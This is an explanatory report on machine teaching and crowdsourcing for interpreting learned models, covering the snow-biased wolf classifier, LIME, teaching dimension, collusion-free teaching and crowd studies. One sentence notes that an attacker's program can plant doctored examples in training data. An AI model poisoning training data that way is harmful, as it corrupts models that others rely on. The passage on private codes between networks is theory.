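# Machine teaching and crowdsourcing in the interpretation of learned models

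## Background: learned models, teachers and crowd workers

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples so that a learner arrives at a rule the teacher already knows. Crowdsourcing is the practice of splitting work into small tasks and offering them online to many people, most of them without special training. Both are used in interpreting learned models, which means finding out what rule a computer program has picked up from data. People supply the examples that such programs learn from, and well-chosen examples can also show people what a program does. Crowd workers do much of the work in both cases. They label data, name parts of a model, look for its mistakes, and take the tests that researchers use to judge whether an explanation has taught people anything.

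### What a learned model is

A learned model is a function (a procedure that turns an input into an output) whose details come from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. Take a program that receives a photograph and returns "wolf" or "husky". The programmer fixes only the general form of the calculation, which contains many adjustable numbers, the parameters. A training procedure then sets the parameters so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of photographs. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write a common version of the procedure as

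$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

Here D is the set of examples, each an input x with its label y, and θ stands for the parameters. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on one example, and the last term penalizes large parameters, with weight λ. Training returns the parameters with the lowest total. Since no term in the formula refers to wolves, parameters that give the right labels with a small penalty achieve a low total, whatever property of the photographs they use.

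Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, picked 20 photographs by hand to build a small example of this. Every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used these photographs to train a logistic regression classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. The features were numbers from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Wolves and snow appeared in exactly the same training photographs, so training could not separate the two.

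Some models can be understood by reading their parameters. If a classifier of product reviews uses ten words, a reader can learn most of its rule from weights such as a large positive one on "excellent". But each weight in the wolf classifier applies to a number that Inception computes from pixels. These numbers have no names, and no single weight corresponds to snow, so a reader can inspect every weight without learning the rule. Deep networks are even harder to interpret because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the effect of one parameter depends on a great many others.

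Testing a model on examples held back from training is a limited check, since those examples usually come from the same source and contain the same accidental patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier to tell Christian from atheist posts in an old collection of newsgroup messages, and a second on the same messages after removing many words that would not carry over to other texts, such as author names and header lines. The first scored higher on held-back newsgroup messages (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%), so choosing by the held-back score would have selected the model that did worse on the web pages.

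### Units, activations and sparse autoencoders

Much interpretation work studies parts of a model that are larger than a single parameter but smaller than the whole. A unit is a part of a network whose activity one can read off as a number, called its activation, for each input. The standard example is the neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a language model as one of the intermediate dimensions in the feed-forward part of a layer. The network takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a non-linear function, and the neuron has "fired" if the result is positive.

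We can interpret an image network the same way. We run ten thousand photographs through it, sort them by how strongly they activate one unit, and look at the top twenty. If all twenty show snow, a decent first guess is that the unit detects snow.

Often the top twenty have nothing obvious in common. Many neurons activate for several unrelated sorts of input, a property called polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of activations across many of them. If that is right, individual neurons are the wrong units to label. To find better units, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, with only a few active for any one input, and to rebuild the original activations from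 that list. They then interpret the entries of the list, called features, instead of neurons, hoping that each stands for one concept. Results have been mixed, and Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool that looks for one concept chosen in advance.

### Two meanings of "machine teaching"

Zhu and colleagues treat machine teaching as the mathematical inverse of training. An ordinary learner is given examples and has to find the parameters, whereas a teacher already has the target parameters and searches for a small set of examples from which the learner will recover them. The smallest number of examples that suffices is called the teaching dimension. Examples are useful because a teacher may be unable to give the learner its knowledge directly. In their illustration, a geologist can tell igneous from sedimentary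 rock but cannot copy that ability into a student's head, and so has to pick informative rocks to show. The teacher and the learner can each be a person or a machine. A tutoring program that selects exercises is a machine teaching a person, and an expert who picks documents to train a text classifier is a person teaching a machine. The same mathematics applies when an attacker's program slips doctored examples into someone else's training data, which is a machine teaching a machine.

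By this definition the 20 wolf photographs were a teaching set, and a successful one. The target just happened to be "snow".

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, use the same term for something closer to a branch of software engineering. They are concerned that too few people know how to build models, and they use "machine teaching research" to mean work that makes "the teacher more productive at building machine learning models". The teacher is someone who knows the subject, such as gardening, but not the algorithms. This person can supply labels, features, or constraints such as "no page belongs to both of these categories". They compare teaching to programming because both produce a function.

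The two senses differ in how they treat the target concept. Zhu and colleagues mostly assume it is fixed, while Simard and colleagues stress that real teachers change their minds. For example, someone labelling web pages on gardening might first include botanical gardens, then decide they don't belong and have to redo those labels. Simard and colleagues' tools therefore have to help the teacher work out what the concept is. Only the mathematical sense covers teaching a person what a model has learned, and this report uses "machine teaching" in that sense from here on.

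### A crowd task from posting to payment

A crowd platform is a website where people pay others to do small jobs. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and at one point had more than 500,000 workers, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) surveys the use of crowds in machine learning research, and most of the paid crowd work it covers took place on Mechanical Turk, so the platform still matters for reading the evidence.

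Suppose a researcher wanted labels for a thousand photographs of wolves and huskies. As the "requester", she wrote instructions, ideally with sample pictures and a rule for doubtful cases, and posted the photographs in batches with a stated payment. She could restrict the job to workers in a given country, or to those who had had more than, say, 97% of their past work approved. A worker chose a batch from the list, which started a timer, and submitted the answers. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work, which released the payment, or reject it. She could also add a bonus. Amazon took no part in the decision and, in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, advised workers who disputed a rejection to write to the requester. A rejected worker lost a few cents and also had a lower approval rate, which could exclude them from later jobs.

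Tasks on Mechanical Turk usually paid a few cents. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines and that the work was otherwise typically underpaid. Pay varies among research studies, and *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) reports a rate of $15 an hour. Prolific, a British platform for research participants that is still running, enforces a minimum of $8 or £6 an hour and recommends £12, according to its *Methodological justification pack*.

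Any single answer may be careless or wrong, so requesters usually give each item to several raters and combine the results. The simplest method is a majority vote. Vaughan describes a better method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979 and much later work builds on. It starts with the majority label for each item and estimates how reliable each worker is, assuming those labels are correct. It then assumes the reliability estimates are correct and works out the most likely label for each item. These two steps repeat until the labels stop changing. Requesters can also mix in "gold-standard" items whose answers they already know.

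Studies in which people read and judge instead of labelling can use attention checks. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows two kinds. Instructional manipulation checks catch people who skip the instructions, for instance by telling them to tick a particular box regardless of the question. The other kind is a nonsensical question to which an attentive reader can give only one sensible answer. Comprehension checks instead test whether a participant has understood what the study requires.

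Redundancy and checks can repair wrong labels, but they would not have caught the snow problem in the wolf training set. Even if every label were correct and five raters agreed on each, the classifier would come out the same, because the fault lay in which photographs went into the set. Workers who only label the photographs they are given have no say in that. Simard and colleagues describe a problem owner in a product group who writes guidelines and sends out a large batch for labelling, perhaps 50,000 examples, but may then find that the guidelines or the sample were unsuitable and have to start over. They estimate that one full round of building a model this way typically takes weeks.

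### Four roles for crowd workers

Vaughan divides the uses of crowds in machine learning into generating data, evaluating and debugging models, running hybrid systems in which people and programs share a task, and taking part in behavioural studies. When the aim is only to understand a model, it is more useful to group workers by what they contribute to that aim. They can teach the model, describe its parts, search for its failures, or serve as test subjects for explanations of it.

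The teacher supplies labels or, with more freedom, the examples themselves. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* gave crowd workers that freedom through an interface that let people without expertise train their own model. In the wolf case, one worker who contributed a few pictures of huskies in snow would have broken the coincidence the classifier relied on.

A describer looks at the inputs that most activate a unit and writes down what those inputs share. If they are twenty snowy photographs, she might write "snow", "winter" or "white ground". All three descriptions fit the twenty photographs, but they lead to different predictions about which other photographs will activate the unit.

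Searchers look for inputs on which the model goes wrong, or for things it relies on and shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to do the second, using the worse of the two newsgroup classifiers. Each worker saw ten messages, with the ten words that counted most in each, and marked words to delete. Ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers, five new workers cleaned each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers knew nothing about machine learning and hadn't been told that the web pages existed. A full chain of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. The result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the bad features were words, and anyone can see that an author's name has little to do with atheism. The wolf classifier would be harder, because a searcher would have to think of testing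 it on a husky in the snow.

Test subjects receive an explanation and answer questions about the model. In the wolf experiment, the subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, rather than crowd workers, because the task called for some familiarity with misleading correlations. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, two of which were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Ten of the 27 said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts had driven each answer. The number who trusted the model fell to three, and the number who mentioned snow rose to 25. The change is large for such a small group, but no comparison group viewed the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of it may come from being asked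 twice.

Mechanical Turk workers served as test subjects for the newsgroup models. The workers, 100 in each condition, compared explanations from the two classifiers side by side and said which would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, even though it had the lower accuracy score. They did better when an algorithm chose messages to cover the important words than when the messages were chosen at random.

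### Liked, true, or good for prediction

An explanation here means anything that conveys to a person what a model or unit does, such as a set of examples, a photograph with some regions highlighted, a rule or a sentence. It can succeed in three ways that are easy to confuse. People may find it convincing, which researchers call plausibility. It may be true of the model, which they call faithfulness. Or it may let people predict what the model will do.

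The explanation that the wolf classifier recognises wolves by their long muzzles and narrow eyes is plausible, since that is roughly how a person would do it, but it is false. A complete printout of the weights is true but useless to a person trying to predict what the classifier will return for the next photograph. The explanation that it looks for snow comes close to being plausible, true and useful. However, Ribeiro and colleagues report that a light background at the bottom of the picture was enough, so someone who had heard only about snow would do well on winter pictures and should go wrong on a husky lying on pale sand.

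Each property of an explanation needs its own kind of test, because a good result on one does not imply a good result on another. Readers' ratings measure plausibility, so they cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. This is a particular problem for explanations written by language models, which Feldhus and Kopf judge to be more plausible than other kinds but not guaranteed to be faithful.

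Testing whether an explanation is faithful to a model requires some independent knowledge of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their explanation method, LIME, on classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words the classifiers used. LIME varies an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds only near that input. It recovered more than 90% of the words. This is good evidence for small models of this sort, but weaker evidence for a large network, where nobody knows in advance which features the model uses. A description of a unit inside a network can be tested more directly by artificially raising the unit's activation and checking whether the output shifts as the description implies.

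The obvious way to measure prediction is forward simulation, in which people read the explanation, see new inputs and say what the model will return. The question about trust in the wolf experiment measured none of the three. People who understood that classifier better had less reason to trust it.

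## How a few chosen examples can teach a rule

A teacher's advantage is easiest to measure on a very simple rule. Zhu and colleagues use a line from 0 to 1 with a threshold somewhere on it. Points at or above the threshold are labeled "yes", and the rest "no". The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

A learner that receives random points with their correct labels can conclude only that the threshold lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With n random points, neighbours are about 1/n apart, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can ask questions can request the label of the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat this with the remaining half. Ten questions leave an interval of length 1/1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples. If it is at 0.3, she can show a "no" at 0.2995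 and a "yes" at 0.3005, and any learner that gets both labels right has to put the threshold between them. For an error of one in a million, random sampling would take about a million examples and asking would take about 20, while the teacher would still need two, placed closer together.

The advantage of chosen examples comes entirely from knowing the rule in advance, so it is no help to someone trying to discover an unknown rule. In interpretation, however, the model already contains the rule and can label any input. The person doesn't know the rule, and the problem is choosing which inputs and outputs to show them.

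### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, independently arrived at the same way of counting the examples a teacher needs. Teacher and learner start from a shared list of candidate rules, the concept class C. Each rule labels every possible input "yes" or "no". A teaching set for a rule c is a collection of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. (Shinohara and Miyano's word for it was a "key".) The teaching dimension of the class is

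$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

where 𝒯(c) contains all the teaching sets for c, and |T| is the number of examples in T. The minimum picks out the smallest teaching set for one rule, and the maximum then picks the rule for which this smallest set is largest.

Suppose a learner must choose among three rules for the numbers 1 to 8: "all", "even" and "multiple of 4". The number 1 labeled "yes" is enough to teach "all", because 1 fits neither of the other rules. The number 2 labeled "no" is enough to teach "multiple of 4", because 2 fits both of the other rules. Teaching "even" takes two examples: 2 labeled "yes" rules out "multiple of 4", and 1 labeled "no" rules out "all". The teaching dimension of this class, which is the largest number of examples that any of its rules needs, is therefore 2.

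The teaching dimension can be much larger for classes that look just as simple. For example, suppose that in a string of 100 lamps, either every lamp works or exactly one is dead. To convey "lamp 37 is dead", the teacher shows lamp 37. To convey "every lamp works", she has to show all 100, because any lamp she leaves out might be the dead one. This class has 101 rules and a teaching dimension of 100. Goldman and Kearns, who give an equivalent example, prove that a class's teaching dimension is at most one less than its number of rules. They also prove that when a class reaches this maximum, a single rule is responsible. Here, without "every lamp works", one example would be enough to teach each of the other rules.

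Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs. For the lamps it is 1, since no rule allows two dead lamps. Goldman and Kearns also construct classes in which each rule has one input that no other rule labels the same way. A single example is then enough to teach any rule, but the VC dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. So a class that is easy to learn from random examples can be hard to teach, and vice versa.

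Finding the best examples is a separate problem. Shinohara and Miyano prove that finding the smallest key is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large cases. They also show that a greedy procedure gets reasonably close. It repeatedly adds the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, and the resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

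### Why the learner model matters

The teaching dimension assumes a learner that eliminates rules when an example contradicts them and otherwise has no preferences. Few learners are like that. Zhu and colleagues give a more general formulation that leaves the learner open:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathrm{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) \le \epsilon, \quad \hat{\theta} = \mathrm{MachineLearning}(D)$$

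D is the set of examples the teacher shows, and θ̂ is what the learner infers from them. The risk measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target, and ε is the error the teacher will tolerate. The cost can be the number of examples, or it can account for some examples tiring a human student more than others. If the cost is the number of examples and the examples must eliminate every rule except the target, the formula gives the smallest teaching set for the target.

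To solve this problem, the teacher has to know the function MachineLearning(D), that is, how the learner gets from examples to a conclusion. Her assumptions about it are the learner model. Zhu and colleagues show how much depends on them with the rule y = θx, where the target is θ = 1. One example, x = 1 with y = 1, is enough for a learner that fits a line through the origin by ordinary least squares. Now take a learner that uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large values of θ like the one in the training formula for classifiers. It returns

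$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the same example leads this learner to 1/2. To lead it to 1, the teacher has to show x = 1 with the false label y = 2. If she is wrong about λ and it is really 2, this falsely labeled example leads the learner to 2/3. It would lead the least-squares learner to 2. All of these learners are simple and work as designed, but an ideal teaching set for one misleads the others.

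The best examples also depend on the learner when the teacher must choose from existing items instead of making up her own. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that puts its threshold halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the available points are −0.8, −0.45, −0.1, 0.3, 0.46 and 0.9. The learner puts the threshold at 0.1 if given all six points, but at 0.005 if given only −0.45 and 0.46, so it learns more accurately from the two. Ma and colleagues prove that choosing the most symmetric pair from n random points reduces the error from the order of 1/n to the order of 1/n². But a learner that puts its threshold at the lowest "yes" would do worse with the selected pair, putting the threshold at 0.46 instead of 0.3.

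Ma and colleagues suggest using machine teaching to interpret black-box models. From the labelled points around one input, a teacher could pick the few from which a simple local model like LIME's learns best. Those points would also serve as representative examples of how the black box behaves near that input. But they would be chosen to teach the simple model, and a person who looks at them might not draw the same conclusion.

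### A learner who knows that someone chose the examples

Nobody can look up a person's λ. Cognitive scientists often model a human learner as someone who has degrees of belief in several rules and revises them by the laws of probability. Such a learner can also take into account that a teacher picked the examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two parties with a pair of equations:

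$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c) \propto P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c)\, P(c)$$

Here e is an example, c is a rule, and P(c) is the student's prior belief in c, before seeing any examples. The first equation describes a teacher who favours examples that raise the student's belief in the right rule. The second describes a student who considers how likely the teacher would have been to show this example under each rule. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) explains that the teacher picks at random when α is 0 and comes closer to always picking the best example as α grows. When α is 1, the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief in the right rule that it would produce.

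Each equation uses the result of the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. Shafto and colleagues begin with a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit the rule.

Suppose a teacher shows a student numbers from 1 to 8 that fit a rule, and the student starts with equal belief in "all", "even" and "multiple of 4". A number picked at random from those that fit the rule is 2 with probability 1/8 under "all", 1/4 under "even" and 0 under "multiple of 4". After seeing 2, the student's belief in "even" is therefore 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 0.67. The number 4 is a much worse example of "even". Its probabilities under the three rules are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the student's belief in "even" is only 0.29 and "multiple of 4" becomes the most likely rule.

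Now the teacher chooses examples for this student, with α = 1. To teach "even", she shows 2 with probability 0.35 and 4 with probability 0.15. To teach "all", she mostly shows odd numbers, which rule out "even", and shows 2 with probability 0.067. A student who knows how the teacher chooses and sees 2 gives "even" a probability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.067) = 0.84.

| Number shown | Belief in all / even / multiple of 4, if the student assumes a random pick | The same, if the student assumes a helpful pick (one round, α = 1) |
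|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 1.00 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.33 / 0.67 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.84 / 0 |
| 4 or 8 | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.74 |

After a second round of the same reasoning, a student who has seen 2 believes in "even" with probability 0.92. The student infers that a teacher who meant "all" would probably have shown an odd number. Without this inference, the teacher could never rule out "all", because every even number also fits it and she cannot give counterexamples. In the strict sense, "even" has no teaching set made only of numbers that fit.

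Ho and colleagues compare two sets of examples of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. The two sets are equally probable if someone draws numbers at random from a finite list with repeats allowed, but only the second is a sensible way to teach "even", because it rules out many more alternatives. Shafto and colleagues found that the choices their equations converge on match those of human teachers in their experiments. However, people who teach machines often choose differently.

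The extra confidence is justified only if someone chose the examples to be helpful. If the 2 came up by chance, 0.67 is the right degree of belief and 0.84 is too high. A person who mistakes a few arbitrary outputs of a model for a deliberate selection will be overconfident in the same way.

### Private codes

Once teacher and student can rely on each other's habits, they can also cheat, which theorists call collusion or a coding trick. In the simplest version, described by Zhu and colleagues, the two agree in advance how to number the rules and the inputs, and the teacher conveys rule 5 by showing input 5, whatever its label. One example then teaches any rule, so the teaching dimension is 1 for every class that has enough inputs.

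Two neural networks trained together can develop a code that people can't interpret, even if nobody intends it. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) point out in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* that when one network picks examples, another guesses the concept, and both are trained jointly to reduce errors, they can settle on any code that produces correct guesses. The teacher network might use a picture of a giraffe to convey "dog". The student network would learn "dog" quickly and reliably, but the picture would teach a person nothing about dogs. So even if one network teaches another quickly, that is not evidence that the examples mean anything to people.

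Goldman and Kearns exclude codes by requiring the examples to work for every learner whose guess fits them, including learners that have made no agreement with the teacher. The teacher may then need many more examples, as with the 100 lamps. A cooperative student who sees one working lamp could reason that the teacher would have pointed out a dead one, but under this definition the teacher can't rely on the student to do so.

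In *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993, journal version 1996), Goldman and Mathias let the teacher work with one particular learner. Most later theory follows the condition they proposed to prevent collusion. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that, under this condition, a learner who guesses a rule from the teacher's examples must still guess that rule after seeing more examples that agree with it. Suppose the teacher and learner agree that 2 stands for "all" and 4 stands for "even". Both numbers fit both rules, so a learner who sees 2 and 4 would have to guess both "all" and "even". The condition excludes this code because the learner can't give both answers.

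Two later models satisfy the condition. In recursive teaching, the teacher and the student arrange the rules in layers. They put the rules with the smallest teaching sets in the first layer, set those rules aside, and repeat the process with the remaining rules. For the lamps, the 100 rules with a dead lamp form the first layer and need one example each. "Every lamp works" is then the only rule left, so it needs no evidence against the others. In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) introduced the second model, no-clash teaching, which requires only that no two rules fit each other's teaching sets. They proved that no model satisfying the Goldman–Mathias condition can use smaller teaching sets. In the example with the numbers 1 to 8, the no-clash teacher needs one number per rule: 1 for "all", 2 for "even" and 4 for "multiple of 4". The equations of Shafto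 and colleagues favour the same examples.

It is still unknown whether no-clash teaching ever needs more examples than the VC dimension. Recursive teaching sometimes does, and *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) cites classes with VC dimension d for which it needs at least 3d/2. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to prove that no-clash teaching never needs more than d examples for a finite class. Their construction removes rules in rounds, each time taking those that d examples single out among the rules still left. But this is a recursive teaching order, so the argument would also cap recursive teaching at d. The classes cited in the 2015 paper contradict that, so the proof can't be right as it stands. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still describe the question as open.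 They settle it for one family, whose rules have the form "this point and its neighbours" on a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, by showing that two examples are always enough.

Milli and colleagues list other proposals for preventing codes. One requires teaching to work for any ordering of the rules and inputs, which defeats codes based on numbering. Another gives the teacher and the student incompatible sets of rules, so that they have less to agree on. According to Zhu and colleagues, the field has no generally accepted definition of collusion.

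Even a code that passes the Goldman–Mathias test can be meaningless to an outsider. For example, a teacher could keep 1 for "all" and 2 for "even", but convey "multiple of 4" by showing that 3 does not fit. No two rules clash, and a learner can stick to its guesses as more examples come in, but an outsider told only that 3 doesn't fit has no reason to prefer "multiple of 4" to "even". Passing the test guarantees that the teacher and learner share a coherent convention, but a reader who wants to understand a model from examples needs a convention that people already use.

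### Training the student before the teacher

Milli and colleagues first trained a student network on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained a teacher network to choose examples for it. At each step the teacher received the true concept and the student's latest guess, and produced the next example. Because the student had already learned which examples normally go with which concept, the teacher could no longer use a giraffe to teach "dog". This corresponds to one round of the two equations, in which the student assumes random examples and the teacher responds to that student. For comparison, they trained other pairs of networks jointly.

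They tried the method on four kinds of concept, always with two examples from the teacher, and compared its choices with those of a strategy that people find natural.

The simplest concepts were rectangles, which the student had to reconstruct from points inside them. Human teachers tend to give two opposite corners, and the separately trained teacher learned to give points close to opposite corners. The jointly trained pair also solved the task with two examples, but its points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

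For concepts with two peaks, each example was a line, and most lines belonging to a concept had lengths close to one of two values. The natural strategy is to show one line from each peak. The separately trained teacher came closer to this strategy than random examples or the jointly trained teacher did.

The Boolean concepts were combinations of properties, such as "red" or "red circle", and the examples were pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border. The natural strategy is to show two pictures that share only the required properties. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. The teacher followed this strategy in 87% of cases, compared with 36% for random examples and none for the jointly trained teacher. The jointly trained teacher could do worse than chance because it could choose pictures outside the concept,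 while random examples always belonged to it.

The last set used groups of apes, parrots and cats from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs arranged in a hierarchy. To teach "ape", a sensible teacher shows two apes from different branches, such as an orangutan and a siamang, so that the student doesn't infer a narrower group. The separately trained teacher did this every time, while the jointly trained teacher did it at most 20% of the time.

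Milli and colleagues also trained the student on random examples first and then trained both networks jointly. The result was no more interpretable than that of joint training from the start. The student therefore has to stay fixed while the teacher learns, because starting with a sensible student isn't enough.

An experiment on Mechanical Turk tested whether the chosen examples would teach people. Sixty workers each saw two example lines for each of ten two-peaked concepts. Half saw random examples and half saw the teacher's. They then rated how likely five test lines were to belong to the concept. An answer counted as correct only if both high-probability lines scored above 3 out of 5 and all three low-probability lines scored 3 or less. The group with the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, and the other group got 8%. Tossing a coin for each line would give about 3%. Individual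 scores varied widely, with the best person reaching 70% in the taught group and 20% in the random group.

For the Boolean concepts, 80 people saw two pictures for each of ten concepts and then classified four new pictures, two of which belonged to the concept. People shown the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people shown random examples and 50% for guessing. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). No group saw examples chosen by a person, and none saw the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much separate training helps people.

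### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The teacher's examples raised people's scores by only 5 to 10 percentage points over random examples, and people learned the concepts less well than the student network had. In the two-peaked task, part of the reason is the strict scoring, which required five correct judgements at once. Milli and colleagues attributed much of the rest to people's priors. Many people seemed to assume that each concept had one peak. After seeing lines of length 8 and 16, they wrongly judged lengths in between to be very likely. In the Boolean task, people gave too much weight to colour. This explanation fits the answers, but Milli and colleagues inferred it afterwards and did not measure what people believed beforehand.

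A student's prior beliefs can have a strong effect, as the example with the numbers 1 to 8 shows. Suppose the student starts with a belief of 0.8 in "all" and 0.1 in each of the other rules, while the teacher still assumes equal priors. She shows 2, the best example available. If the student assumes she picked it at random, belief in "even" rises only to 0.20, compared with 0.67 under equal priors. If the student assumes she picked it to be helpful, belief rises to 0.39 instead of 0.84. A student whose prior for "even" is zero will never accept it, because the second equation multiplies by the prior. Someone who has never considered that a concept might have two peaks is in roughly that position, and the two peaks are close to the worst examples a teacher could choose for them.

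Choosing examples is harder when many people see the same ones. Zhu and colleagues note that one teaching set generally can't teach everyone in a varied group perfectly, even if the teacher knows exactly how each of them learns. The teacher has to choose between protecting the student who does worst and helping the average one. Anyone who writes a single explanation of a model for a hundred crowd workers faces the same choice, and knows much less about them than the teacher in the theory does.

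People also make mistakes when they apply the rules they are considering. A learner may wrongly decide that 52 is not a multiple of 4, for example, and so discard the right rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) studies such learners. A naive learner eliminates a rule at the first apparent contradiction, so every extra example is another chance to discard the right one. With independent errors on 10% of examples, the right rule survives two examples 81% of the time and ten examples only 35% of the time. The paper proves that extra examples do no harm to another type of learner, which it calls prudent, provided that errors occur less than half the time and at the same rate for all rules. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) models a difficulty that arises earlier, because the learner receives only its own parsed version of the teacher's signal. A student might,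 for example, interpret a photograph as "monkey" when the teacher intends "lesser ape".

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, in *Teaching a black-box learner*, drop even the assumption that the teacher knows which rules the learner is considering. Without feedback from the learner, the teacher may need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, which is no better than random sampling. If she can see the learner's answers while teaching, the number grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/ε. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the ridge-regression learner. If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is guaranteed to teach the target exactly, but she can estimate λ by asking the learner to predict a new item.

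*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) comes closest to the problem of an unknown prior. It deals with a teacher who has lost track of what the learner believes because other people have been teaching it in the meantime. The learner, a robot, chooses an example to show the human what it believes, and the human picks the next lesson accordingly. A human learner can answer questions directly, so Milli and colleagues could have asked, after the first two lines, whether a line of intermediate length would belong. The answer would have tested the one-peak assumption directly while there was still time to show a better example.

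## People teaching models, and what the models learn instead

If a learner eliminates rules that contradict the examples it sees, a teacher should teach it a threshold by showing the two items closest to that threshold, one on each side. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu tested whether people choose such items. Thirty-one people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison taught a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. Then they held up cards to the robot one at a time and said each label, using as few cards as they thought necessary. The robot only turned its gaze towards movement and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know this.

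Nobody started near their own boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. They used about eight cards on average, though the learner in the theory would have needed only two. Fourteen showed clear examples of both kinds early and then moved towards the boundary, and another 14 worked along the scale in one direction. The remaining three, all from the group that could speak freely, showed only graspable objects. They explained to the robot why each object was graspable, so they may have felt that they had already stated the rule. A program that learned only from the labels would have missed these explanations and could have concluded that everything is graspable, since that rule also fits their examples.

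When asked why they hadn't started at the boundary, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues suggest a reason why this could be sensible. Suppose the learner doesn't know which property matters. It considers thresholds on d different properties, such as size, colour and price, and picks at random among the rules that fit the examples so far. The true threshold is at 1/2 on one property, and the teacher shows a "yes" at a and a "no" at b. The learner's expected error is then

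$$R = \frac{(\tfrac12-b)^2 + (a-\tfrac12)^2 + c}{2(a-b+c)}$$

where c adds up the distances between the two objects on all the irrelevant properties. A large distance on an irrelevant property leaves room for many wrong thresholds that still fit both examples.

With only one property, c is 0. Two examples next to the boundary then bring the error close to zero, while the two extremes leave it at 25%. With ten properties, c is about 3 on average. The pair at the boundary now gives an error of 50%, the same as guessing, because nearly all the rules that fit it concern the wrong property. The two extremes give 44%, and the best pair is close to them, at 0.94 and 0.06. As the teacher adds examples, the irrelevant properties drop out quickly, since few of them happen to sort several objects correctly. By the eighth example, the best pair has moved to about 0.61 and 0.39.

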